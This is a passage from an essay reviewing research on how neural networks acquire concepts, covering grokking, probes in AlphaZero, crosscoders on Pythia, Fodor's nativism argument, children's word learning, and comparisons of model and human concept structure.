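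Later work supports a similar explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes an account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays about the same. A network that has grokked should therefore go back to memorising when trained further on a much smaller set of examples, and Varma and colleagues found that it does.

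Weight decay may not be the only cause of grokking. Vimal Thilak and colleagues argue that an instability in some training algorithms can produce it without explicit regularisation. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers soon found grokking in other deep networks, though some had suspected it was unique to transformers.

Beckmann and Queloz treat grokking as an early sign that training can produce more than memorised patterns, and they cite evidence that a network's internal complexity usually falls when it groks. But this network's only task is addition, so it can't apply what it has learned to anything else. It has acquired a procedure, which is at most a small part of having the concept ADDITION.

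### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, so any human chess concepts it has can't have come from imitating people. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) investigated which of these concepts appear in its network, and when during training.

They counted as a concept any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts, such as king safety, from the chess program Stockfish, and added 116 of their own. They then trained a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at many checkpoints over a million training steps. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

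r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The positions came from a fixed collection of human games, so any change in the score had to come from a change in the network.

Many concepts became readable at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Nanda and colleagues, summarising the study, put this between steps 10,000 and 30,000. A second training run gave very similar results, which suggests that the timing depends more on the game and the training method than on the random starting weights.

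McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of who was winning from the values of these concepts. Early in training, material (the value of the pieces each side has left) was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

These dates are hard to interpret because the position contains all the information from the start, and the network can only make it easier to read. For example, the network's inputs list where each kind of piece stands, so a linear probe could calculate a simple count of the pieces as a weighted sum of those inputs, without using the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their probes with others that read the input directly, and with probes for random numbers. For material, the date when the network's estimate began to follow it is more informative than the date when a probe could read it.

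Even that date doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, their method measures only correlation. The study gives good evidence about when information about many human concepts became easy to read, but it doesn't explain what made the network acquire them. (Researchers have since used AlphaZero's training history to find chess concepts that were new to people, which *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes teaching to four grandmasters.)

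### Features in language models

Sparse autoencoders are difficult to use on a series of checkpoints. A separate dictionary for each checkpoint would leave researchers to guess which entries correspond, and a feature's direction can change as the network learns. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one shared dictionary, called a crosscoder, on 32 checkpoints at once. They did this for two models from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published 154 checkpoints from training. The crosscoder reconstructs the activations at checkpoint *t* as

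âₜ(x) = f₁(x)·d₁ₜ + f₂(x)·d₂ₜ + … + cₜ

For a given text *x*, each feature has the same strength *f* at every checkpoint, but its direction *d* can differ. If the model has no feature for plural nouns at step 500, the penalty on active features pushes the plural-noun direction at that step towards zero length. The length therefore indicates how far a feature has developed. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect when each feature was active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length.

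Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, some abruptly and some slowly, and generally lasted for most of the remaining checkpoints. The loss had already fallen quickly before step 1,000, while the models were mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow others. So the deflationary view that a language model only reproduces statistical patterns in words seems roughly right about the first 1% of training in these models.

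More complex features tended to form later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, from 1 for a feature that responds to a single word to 5 for one that unites many contexts under a theme. The correlation between this rating and the time when a feature peaked was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. This trend can be consistent with the theory of learning speeds, on which broad distinctions come before fine ones. The order in that theory depends on how much of the data a pattern accounts for, and a feature that unites varied contexts may still account for very little of it.

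They also tested what the features do in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark phrases like "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's performance on tasks like this one, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. This is causal evidence about how the model produces its answers at a given checkpoint, but not about what caused those features to form.

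A model's representations can keep changing after its test scores stop improving, so behavioural tests can miss these changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare pairs and triplets of checkpoints. It found that even after accuracy had levelled off, more general features replaced ones that responded to particular tokens. One of these later features responded to nouns formed from verbs.

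Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tried to link the timing to the training objective. They trained probes for 12 properties, such as a word's part of speech, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They then measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the activations along each probe's directions. If a probe uses *k* directions in a layer of *d* dimensions, and a share π of the squared loss gradient lies along them, then

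engagement = log₂(π ÷ (k/d))

Engagement is zero when a probe's directions capture the same share of the gradient as random directions would on average. "Concept energy" is the engagement for the real property minus the engagement for a control probe trained on randomly assigned labels. For example, if a layer has 1,024 dimensions and the probe uses 15 of them, random directions would capture about 1.5% of the gradient on average. If the real probe's directions capture 6% and the control's capture 3%, their engagement is about 2 and 1, so the concept energy is about 1.

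The first clear peak in concept energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. We would expect this order if pressure from the loss produces the representation. However, almost half the energy curves had more than one peak, and choosing the first favours an early date. When Wang and colleagues instead dated each property by when half its total energy had accumulated, energy came first for only four properties in each model. They also caution that the measure isn't evidence that a model uses a concept, and a loss that is sensitive to a direction doesn't show that the weights are changing to strengthen it.

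For subject-verb agreement, they could compare these dates with the model's behaviour. In the smaller model, the probe improved fastest around step 297 and concept energy peaked around step 357, which they count as simultaneous given the spacing of the checkpoints. The model's ability to choose the grammatical sentence improved fastest much later, around step 1,414. The probe's early improvement may reflect something much simpler than agreement, because the last word before the verb is enough to predict whether the verb is singular or plural 84.7% of the time, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the model represented agreement long before using it.

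### Concepts that ordinary prompts don't bring out

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, give clearer evidence that a model can acquire a concept without being able to express it. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To draw one, a model has to vary colour and size independently, a modest form of recombination.

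At first the models drew something close to one of the kinds they had seen. In some of five training runs, they began drawing small blue circles from ordinary prompts after about 8,000 steps, but in the others they never did. Park and colleagues could get them from every run after about 6,000 steps. To do so, they either added or subtracted the directions for particular concepts, such as blue, in the model's internal representation of the prompt, or exaggerated the colour in the prompt itself, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

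An intervention can produce behaviour that a network would never normally show, as the Golden Gate Claude demonstration did. But both methods here failed at earlier checkpoints and began to work at about the same step, so the network itself must have changed. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier checkpoints, and the combined model could draw the circles from about the same step. So the later stage of learning seems to mostly connect prompts to a representation that the model already had.

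Whether the model had the concept BLUE at step 6,000 depends on what concepts are. If they are representations, it probably did, at least in the minimal sense that it had a representation of blue it could combine with either size. If they are abilities, the answer depends on whether an ability counts when only a researcher's intervention can trigger it. Park and colleagues compare the model to a bilingual person who rarely speaks her second language but still knows it. The comparison fits less well for the runs in which ordinary prompts never worked, because a bilingual person can usually switch languages when asked.

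They also changed the training data to see how it affected learning. The models learned colour sooner when red and blue contrasted more strongly, and learned size sooner when the sizes differed more. In another experiment, they hid the word "red" in some of the captions for red triangles. The more often they hid it, the more the models' response to requests for a blue triangle shifted, first to purple triangles and eventually to red ones. The models had learned to treat redness as part of being a triangle. When the word was hidden in half of those captions, exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

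Park and colleagues conclude that the models acquire these capabilities suddenly, even internally, unlike the networks that grok. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that a model can have a capability without showing it. The researchers judged each checkpoint by whether the finished picture was right, and such a test can make a gradual change look sudden, as test accuracy did for modular addition. Most of the experiments also used tiny pictures and concepts with only two values. In a more realistic test with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts failed to produce a woman in a hat within two million training steps, although interventions could produce one.

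### Looking for transitions

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure changes during training. Much of it looks for stages separated by fairly quick transitions. The training loss is a poor guide to these transitions because it averages over everything the model is learning, so it can fall smoothly while one ability appears and another fades. Researchers therefore track several measures and look for sharp changes. The choice of measure matters because, according to teaching notes from Bau Lab, a probe's accuracy can show when a concept becomes linearly readable, while the effect of removing a component shows when the network starts to depend on that component.

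Another approach requires no list of concepts. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. For a small number ε, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current minimum is roughly proportional to

ε^λ

Making ε ten times smaller leaves a tenth of the volume if λ is 1, and a thousandth if λ is 3. A higher λ therefore means that fewer nearby settings would do equally well, and researchers treat it as a sign of a more complex solution. A change in λ's trend suggests that a new stage has begun, but researchers still have to examine the network to find out what changed.

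*Stagewise development in neural networks* describes the stages a small language model went through during training. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned longer sequences. Next, some attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) began to attend to the previous token. Finally, the model completed an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If "Humber Bridge" occurs early in a text and "Humber" comes up again, the circuit predicts "Bridge". Earlier heads mark each token with the one before it, so "Bridge" is marked as following "Humber". When "Humber" reappears, later heads attend to the token with that mark and copy it.

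Ge and colleagues found the same order in Pythia-6.9B. Features for the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features formed between 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads need information from the previous-token heads, so the way the circuit works helps to explain this order. A more direct test would be to block the previous-token heads throughout training and see whether induction heads still form.

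This kind of experiment cannot be run on models that have already finished training, such as those in the Pythia studies. To learn why a language model acquires a representation of bridges, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with all indirect descriptions of bridges removed. If a shared representation is worthwhile because descriptions vary, it should form later in the second model, or not at all. Nanda and colleagues came closest to explaining the timing and cause of an acquisition, because they knew the finished algorithm and could vary the training that produced it. Even so, they explain why the algorithm replaced the memorised answers better than how training assembled it, or why it came to use those five frequencies.

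## Do networks acquire concepts the way people do?

Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a basic concept applies to children as much as to networks. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) describes his own example, an experiment in which someone sorts cards into those that are "flurg" and those that aren't, and hears after each card whether she was right. Suppose "flurg" means green. She may guess that it means circular, then drop the guess when a red circle turns out not to be flurg. She succeeds once she guesses that flurg things are green. But she couldn't have made that guess without the concept GREEN, so she has learned a new word for a concept she already had.

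Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, set the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. All learning consists of testing hypotheses.
2. To learn a concept is therefore to confirm a hypothesis about its meaning.
3. A learner can't confirm a hypothesis that she can't represent.
4. If her existing concepts can't define the new one, she can't represent the hypothesis.
5. So she can learn only those concepts that her existing concepts can define.

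This allows her to learn GREEN OR SQUARE. Fodor's argument becomes radical when he adds that hardly any concept expressed by a single word has a definition. For example, the verb "paint" can't just mean "cover with paint", because someone who kicks over a bucket may cover her shoes with paint without painting them. Adding that she must do it on purpose doesn't help, because Michelangelo deliberately covered the tip of his brush with paint but wasn't painting the brush. Fodor concluded that PAINT, CARBURETTOR and nearly all other concepts expressed by single words are innate. Since an adult knows at least 60,000 words, this implies a great many innate concepts.

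Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburettors. Laurence and Margolis think it is too hasty to reject the conclusion this way without finding the mistake in the argument.

### Does gradient descent escape the argument?

Gradient descent is a counterexample to step 1 if it counts as learning. Fodor had a reason to deny that it does, because he thought learning differs from other ways of gaining a concept in that it proceeds rationally, from one contentful state to another that the first supports. A blow to the head or futuristic brain surgery might also leave someone with a new concept, but neither is learning.

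Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, replies with the example of NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to turn written English into a code for its pronunciation. After training, the activation patterns in its hidden layer fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. The programmers had supplied the correct sounds but had not asked for this division. Before training, the hidden units already correlated with many properties of the text, but Shea argues that they didn't represent any of those properties. Shea therefore explains how the two groups formed by citing those correlations and the network's errors, rather than an inference from earlier representations.

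Fodor usually answered that such networks only build representations out of simpler ones, which repeats the old idea that concepts are definitions. Shea points to a network that classified colours from 12 measurements of reflected light, each written as eight binary digits. Each of the network's 96 inputs was one digit, which meant nothing without the other seven in its measurement, so the network's representations of colour could not be combinations of what its individual inputs represented.

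Training also differs from a blow to the head. The blow might produce a representation of vowels in someone who had never encountered one, whereas NETtalk came to separate vowels from consonants because of how they behave in English. That seems enough to count training as learning, and if so, step 1 is false. Fodor later accepted that people can acquire concepts without testing hypotheses, though he still thought that innate constraints determined the result.

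However, the reply partly changes the subject, because Fodor's conclusion was about concepts and Shea deliberately applies the argument to representations in general. NETtalk could not use its division between vowels and consonants to think about anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of France is a much better candidate for a concept, but nobody has traced how the model acquired it. Gradient descent can produce new representations that are neither defined in terms of old ones nor inferred from them, but this doesn't yet explain how a learner gets from such representations to a concept that it can recombine and reason with.

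### How children learn to count

Susan Carey's account of number is the best-known attempt to explain such a step in children. According to Clatterbuck and Gentry's summary, she holds that infants start with two separate systems. One tracks individual objects precisely, but only up to three or four. The other estimates the size of a collection and tells collections apart by the ratio of their sizes, so 5 and 6 are easier to distinguish than 25 and 26. Neither system can represent exactly seven.

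Young children first learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list. Between about 24 and 30 months they learn what "one" means. They hand over one toy when asked for one, but may hand over two, three or four when asked for two. Six months to a year later they understand "two", and some months after that "three". Then, at around three and a half, they can suddenly match every number word they can recite to a collection of the right size.

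Carey calls this bootstrapping. The child learns how a set of symbols relate to one another before learning what they mean, so the memorised list serves at first as a placeholder. The child then notices that moving one word along the list is like adding one object to a collection, and concludes that each word stands for one more than the word before it.

Georges Rey objects that this is circular, because to notice the analogy the child must already represent the relation of being one greater, which is the concept she is supposed to be acquiring. Jacob Beck replies that the child only needs a procedure for matching words to small collections, and doesn't need to represent what the procedure does. In *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* (2011), a commentary on Carey's book, Shea suggests that Carey avoids Fodor's paradox by giving up the assumption that psychology can explain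 acquisition only as a rational transition. This removes the circularity but leaves the decisive step undescribed, since, as Clatterbuck and Gentry point out, Carey doesn't specify the learning process behind the analogy.

A language model trained only on text is in some ways like a child with a placeholder, because it learns how number words relate to one another before anything connects them to collections of objects. But the child had two systems for representing quantity before learning the words, and can use those systems to interpret them. A language model has no such systems built in.

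### Changing the space

Clatterbuck and Gentry think simple machine-learning methods can supply the missing process. They treat a concept as a region in a similarity space. Such a space helps a learner only if concepts have reasonably tidy shapes, so they work on the assumption that a natural concept is convex, meaning that anything between two of its instances is also an instance. This brings back a version of Fodor's problem, because the learner seems limited to the convex regions of the space she started with. They reply that learning can change the space itself.

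For example, a ship can pass a drawbridge only when the bridge is up, and a car can cross only when it is down. If we score "up" and "ship" as 1 and "down" and "car" as −1, we can add a third dimension by multiplying the two scores.

| Bridge | Traveller | Product | Can it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up (1) | Ship (1) | 1 | Yes |
| Down (−1) | Car (−1) | 1 | Yes |
| Up (1) | Car (−1) | −1 | No |
| Down (−1) | Ship (1) | −1 | No |

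In the original two dimensions, the point halfway between the two "yes" cases is also halfway between the two "no" cases, so any convex region containing one pair overlaps any convex region containing the other. The new dimension separates the pairs, and PASSABLE becomes a natural concept. Clatterbuck and Gentry call two systems of concepts incommensurate when the natural concepts of one are not natural concepts of the other.

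A defender of Fodor could answer that the new dimension is defined as the product of two old ones, so the learner has changed which concepts are easy to learn but not which are possible to learn. This describes the arithmetic fairly, but a network can compute a product without having a concept of multiplication, and such a network could not have stated the definition as a hypothesis beforehand. Clatterbuck and Gentry add that a learner who starts out with the transformed space may have no way to recover the dimensions behind it.

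They argue that language plays a large part in these changes, because learners can infer from a shared label that things which look different belong together. Someone who groups animals by appearance will put whales with fish, until the word "mammal" gives her a reason to add a dimension that separates them. In an experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues, people learned to approach one kind of alien and flee another. Those who also saw the nonsense labels "leebish" and "grecious" learned the difference faster and more accurately, without extra practice.

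For number, Clatterbuck and Gentry cite an experiment in which Margaret Livingstone and colleagues trained rhesus macaques to choose the larger of two quantities, shown either as dots or as symbols. There were 21 symbols in a fixed order, and choosing the seventeenth earned 17 pulses of juice. The monkeys became less precise with dots as the quantities grew, but their accuracy with symbols did not fall in this way. They could also immediately compare a symbol with a set of dots. Clatterbuck and Gentry suggest that labels turn the rough sense of quantity into a scale with distinct, evenly spaced steps, and that children could extend such a scale without noticing Carey's analogy.

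They present this as a possible route and don't claim that children take it. The monkeys' performance falls short of the child's in an important way, because they had learned the value of all 21 symbols through juice rewards, while a child who understands "three" works out "five" and "six" without learning them separately.

### One child's recordings

Even if networks and children change their representations in similar ways, they learn from very different amounts of data. Vong and Lake (2025) write in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* that models learn from billions or even trillions of words, while children learn from millions. A child who had heard 100 million words, the upper limit in a competition for training models on child-sized data, would have heard one ten-thousandth as many words as a model trained on a trillion.

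Earlier, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this difference in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours they used gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covered about 1% of the time he was awake.

One part of the network turned a frame into a vector, and another part did the same for an utterance. Training made the two vectors more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't. For one frame in a batch, the loss is

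loss = −ln [exp(s/τ) ÷ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)]

where *s* is the frame's similarity to its own utterance, s₁, s₂ and so on are its similarities to every utterance in the batch, and τ controls how sharply differences count. Suppose the batch has four utterances, the right one has a similarity of 0.3, and the others have 0.1. With τ at 0.07, the value that Vong and Lake used later, the fraction is 0.85 and the loss is 0.16. Nobody told the network which object a word referred to. It had to rely on balls being in view more often when someone said "ball".

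To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. One test used frames from the child's recordings, and the other used objects on a white background.

| Version | Child's own frames, 22 categories | Objects on white, 64 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
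| Same, with an untrained visual part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The drop in performance after mispairing shows that the network learned from words and objects occurring together. The network nearly matched CLIP on the child's frames, but this is less impressive than it looks because even CLIP did poorly on ambiguous categories such as "hand" and "floor". On clear pictures, CLIP was almost perfect, while the child's network scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 categories.

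The network also acquired a thin kind of concept. Its vector for "stairs" picked out both indoor and outdoor stairs, which form separate clusters, so it could generalise across some differences in appearance. The tests didn't measure whether it could infer anything about stairs or combine STAIRS with another concept. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise meaningfully. The results support his claim for matching common nouns to pictures, which is a small part of what the largest models do.

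Vong and Lake later used automatic transcripts to extend the work to about 500 hours of video from three children. They trained one network only on videos of the first child that the original study hadn't used. It scored 57.1% on the original test, so the earlier result did not depend on taking test frames from the training videos. With about 3.5 times the original data, the score rose only to 63.2%. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%.

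Jeffrey Bowers has argued that differences between how such networks and children learn undermine any conclusions about children. For example, Vong and Lake trained their networks on up to 100 passes through the data, while a child experiences each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) partly answers this objection with a network that learned which words go with which objects from a single pass through the recordings in order.

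### What children bring to the data

Unlike a network initialised with random weights, a child starts with built-in biases. Within half an hour of birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns arranged like a face. In the theory of John Morton and Mark Johnson, which Shea uses as an example, this crude, evolved bias keeps faces in view, and a separate system then learns from experience to recognise particular people, such as a parent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that infants in their first year rely on assumptions about objects and agents to track things, though it isn't clear that these early representations are concepts.

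The success of general-purpose networks doesn't show that children learn without such biases. Rothschild notes that it doesn't weaken the evidence from developmental psychology for innate biases about number, agents and space. In his view, AI undermines only the old argument that concepts must be innate because no workable theory of learning exists. Built-in structure can also help a network. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a network designed to pick out candidate objects and follow them through the moments around an utterance. This bias, similar to one that infants seem to have, produced a modest gain of 2.6 percentage points over the original head-camera network on a 15-category version of the test.

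Children also choose much of what they learn from. A toddler who wants to know what a cup does can drop it, while the head-camera network could not act. The network still benefited from the child's exploration, because the camera pointed wherever he turned his head. The study therefore doesn't show that a passive learner could do as well with footage that nobody had selected. AlphaZero is closer to a child in this respect, since its own moves determined the positions it learned from, though it could play far more games than any person.

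Other people make the evidence more useful too. The lowest-scoring network learned from recordings of a child whose parents often discussed things out of view. Children can learn words by overhearing, but Vong and Lake note that the words usually have to be relevant to what the child can see. In the original study, a picture that someone had labelled directly was at least as useful as seven that merely occurred with an ordinary utterance. An adult who holds up a cup and says "cup" gives a child something close to a labelled picture.

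### Learning from a few examples

High-school graduates who know 60,000 words have learned about ten a day for 17 years, often after meeting each word only a few times. Large language models can learn from a single example, which critics once assumed neural networks could not do. They do this without gradient descent, which needs many small corrections. A user can define a word or give a few examples in the prompt, and the model can then use the word correctly although none of its weights have changed. Rothschild distinguishes this fast processing from the slow learning that made it possible.

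Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, studied the fast kind of concept learning with a task much like Fodor's. They invented the word "bnik" and gave models 20 examples of its use, half of them positive. In a typical example, there are 15 apples and Alice has 10 of them, so she has bnik of the apples. The model then had to judge a new case.

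Each version of "bnik" followed a rule, and the researchers measured the rule's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest description. "Less than 5" has one operator. "Between 5 and 10" has three, because it means more than 5 *and* less than 10. They tested 18 rules at each of five levels of complexity on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2. From the simplest level to the most complex, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and from 90% to 74% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Guessing would score 50%. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. The weakest, for the largest model, fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.065). Each correlation was calculated from only five averages, which don't show how much accuracy varied among rules of the same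 complexity.

Wang and colleagues compare this with Jacob Feldman's 2000 finding that people have more trouble learning a concept when its shortest logical formula is longer. They didn't test people on their own task, so the resemblance is only broad. The results also don't quite establish a preference for simple rules, because a model might identify a complex rule correctly and then make mistakes applying it. A more direct test would use examples that fit two rules, such as "more than 5" and "more than 5 but not 7", and then ask about 7. A model that preferred the simpler rule would classify 7 as fitting. Wang and colleagues left out rules this similar because a high score would not have shown which one a model had learned.

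A model working out what "bnik" means is in much the same position as Fodor's participant learning "flurg". Every rule in the study combines ideas such as MORE THAN and AND, which the models had presumably acquired in training, so a model could learn a rule from the prompt without gaining anything its existing concepts couldn't define. Fodor's argument permits this kind of learning. Learning a concept that existing ones can't define, which he thought impossible, would have to happen in the weights, where networks still depend on far more data than a child receives.

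## Do networks end up with the same concepts as people?

However a network acquires its concepts, we can ask whether they match ours. Checking that it applies them to the same things is a weak test. Take a footbridge, a railway bridge and a pier, and suppose that two systems register two properties of each: whether it reaches the other side, and whether it is for people on foot. Both systems count whatever reaches the other side as a bridge. The first gives that property an importance of 2 and the other an importance of 1, and the second system does the reverse. If we add up the differences between two objects, each multiplied by the property's importance, we get these distances:

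| Pair | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge and railway bridge | 1 | 2 |
| Footbridge and pier | 2 | 1 |
| Railway bridge and pier | 3 | 3 |

Both systems give the same answers about which objects are bridges and which are for walkers. But when asked for the odd one out of the three, the first picks the pier and the second picks the railway bridge.

Psychologists have long used such odd-one-out choices to study people's concepts, and they can give a network the same task. They can also ask for ratings of how similar two things are or how strongly a word has some property, or have people list the properties that come to mind. Researchers can also use brain scans to check whether objects that produce similar activity in a person's brain have similar activation vectors in a network.

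Brains and networks don't have matching parts, so researchers often compare only the distances. They list the distance between every pair of objects in each system and correlate the two lists, a method called representational similarity analysis. One common measure is the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists. In the example, two of the three pairs change places, so ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

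### Everyday objects

Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. More than 12,000 people have picked the odd one out from sets of three objects, making 4.7 million choices in total. These choices cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets. People often disagree, so even a perfect model of the average person would predict only about two thirds of individual choices.

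Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected as many choices from each of two models. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the photographs. Separately for people and for each model, the researchers then fitted a short list of non-negative numbers to each object to best predict the choices. Each place in the list is a dimension, and the objects that score highest on it suggest what it stands for. They kept 66 dimensions in all three cases.

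The dimensions from the models were mostly easy to interpret, and many matched human ones, such as those for animals, food and vehicles. When Du and colleagues used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories, they sorted 83% correctly with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's. But people had dimensions for white, red, black, and tubular or rounded shapes that the researchers didn't find in either model. The models also had narrower dimensions that people lacked, such as those for vegetables, headgear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can recognise vegetables and may just group them under food.

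These dimensions come from the models' answers, which may not reflect their internal states. Du and colleagues checked this on two open models. In Qwen2-VL, which takes images, similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while similarities based on its activation vectors correlated with people's at 0.42. The two sets correlated with each other at 0.38. In Llama 3.1, a text model, the gap was small (0.51 against 0.49). Answers are the right thing to measure if concepts are abilities, but if concepts are representations, studies of closed models, which rely on answers, could make the models' concepts look more human than they are. The researchers may also have compared vectors the model doesn't rely on when it chooses.

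*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* directly measured the internal states of Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text. The researchers gave the model definitions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. The researchers treated the model's activation vector for each definition as its representation of the concept. Using definitions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat".

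Similarities between these vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector. The vectors also predicted 52% of people's odd-one-out choices. Guessing would get 33%, and the limit set by disagreement between people was 68%, so the vectors got a little over half of the way from guessing to the limit, while FastText got about three tenths of the way. The vectors also predicted finer judgements, such as how fast people think various animals are. The correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 in 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a property.

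The model's errors were concentrated where people had chosen by colour or texture, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that some human dimensions were missing. The study shows that prediction can produce a human-like arrangement of concepts, but the researchers warn that a language model doesn't necessarily draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text.

Both studies also report a match with brain activity. Du and colleagues found that the models' dimensions corresponded to activity in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. Any system that separates people and places from other objects would match such regions to some extent, so this match adds less to the behavioural evidence than it might seem. The Llama study is more informative because it compared several sets of vectors on the same scans. Llama's vectors explained considerably more of the activity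 than FastText's, but vectors fitted to people's odd-one-out choices explained activity in early visual areas that Llama's vectors did not.

### Sensing, moving and feeling

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for the gap in sensory knowledge by having four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or concrete something is. Six measured how much people experience a thing through a given sense, and five covered actions with a given part of the body.

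Xu and colleagues tested whether models agree with individual people less than people agree with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model did.

| Model | Trained on | Other scales (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
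| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did best on the scales that didn't ask about a particular sense or movement, and GPT-4 did far better than the rest. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that advantage. The figure was only 26% for PaLM and Gemini. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped. This is plausible, but the models in each pair probably differed in other ways, and their developers have published few details.

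The ratings measure knowledge of what people report, which is narrower than experience. In their example prompt, Xu and colleagues ask the model how arousing "human beings think each word is". To answer well about flowers, a model needs only what people report about them, which it could have learned from text. A low score is more informative, because it means that the model didn't get even this second-hand knowledge from text.

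Newer models still differ from people, but how much depends on the task. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated limit of 0.89, and larger models' ratings were closer to people's.

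The results were much worse when models had to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted each answer into one of four groups: sensing and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association. They checked whether, for example, the words that drew many emotional answers from people also drew many from the models. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to correlate with each other at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. A second experiment, with other words and other groups, gave almost the same result.

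Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant information but don't use it as people do unless asked. They also found features in Google's Gemma models that track sensory and social content, and steering along these features produced more sensory and social answers, respectively. The gap may also be partly one of style, because developers train chatbots to give useful replies, and chatbots may therefore treat a request for associations as a request for something like a dictionary entry.

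Still, people's answers tend to be consistent across tasks, but models' answers may not be. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the features listed for 30 items with choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. If both tasks draw on the same stored concepts, the two sets of answers should show similar relationships among the items.

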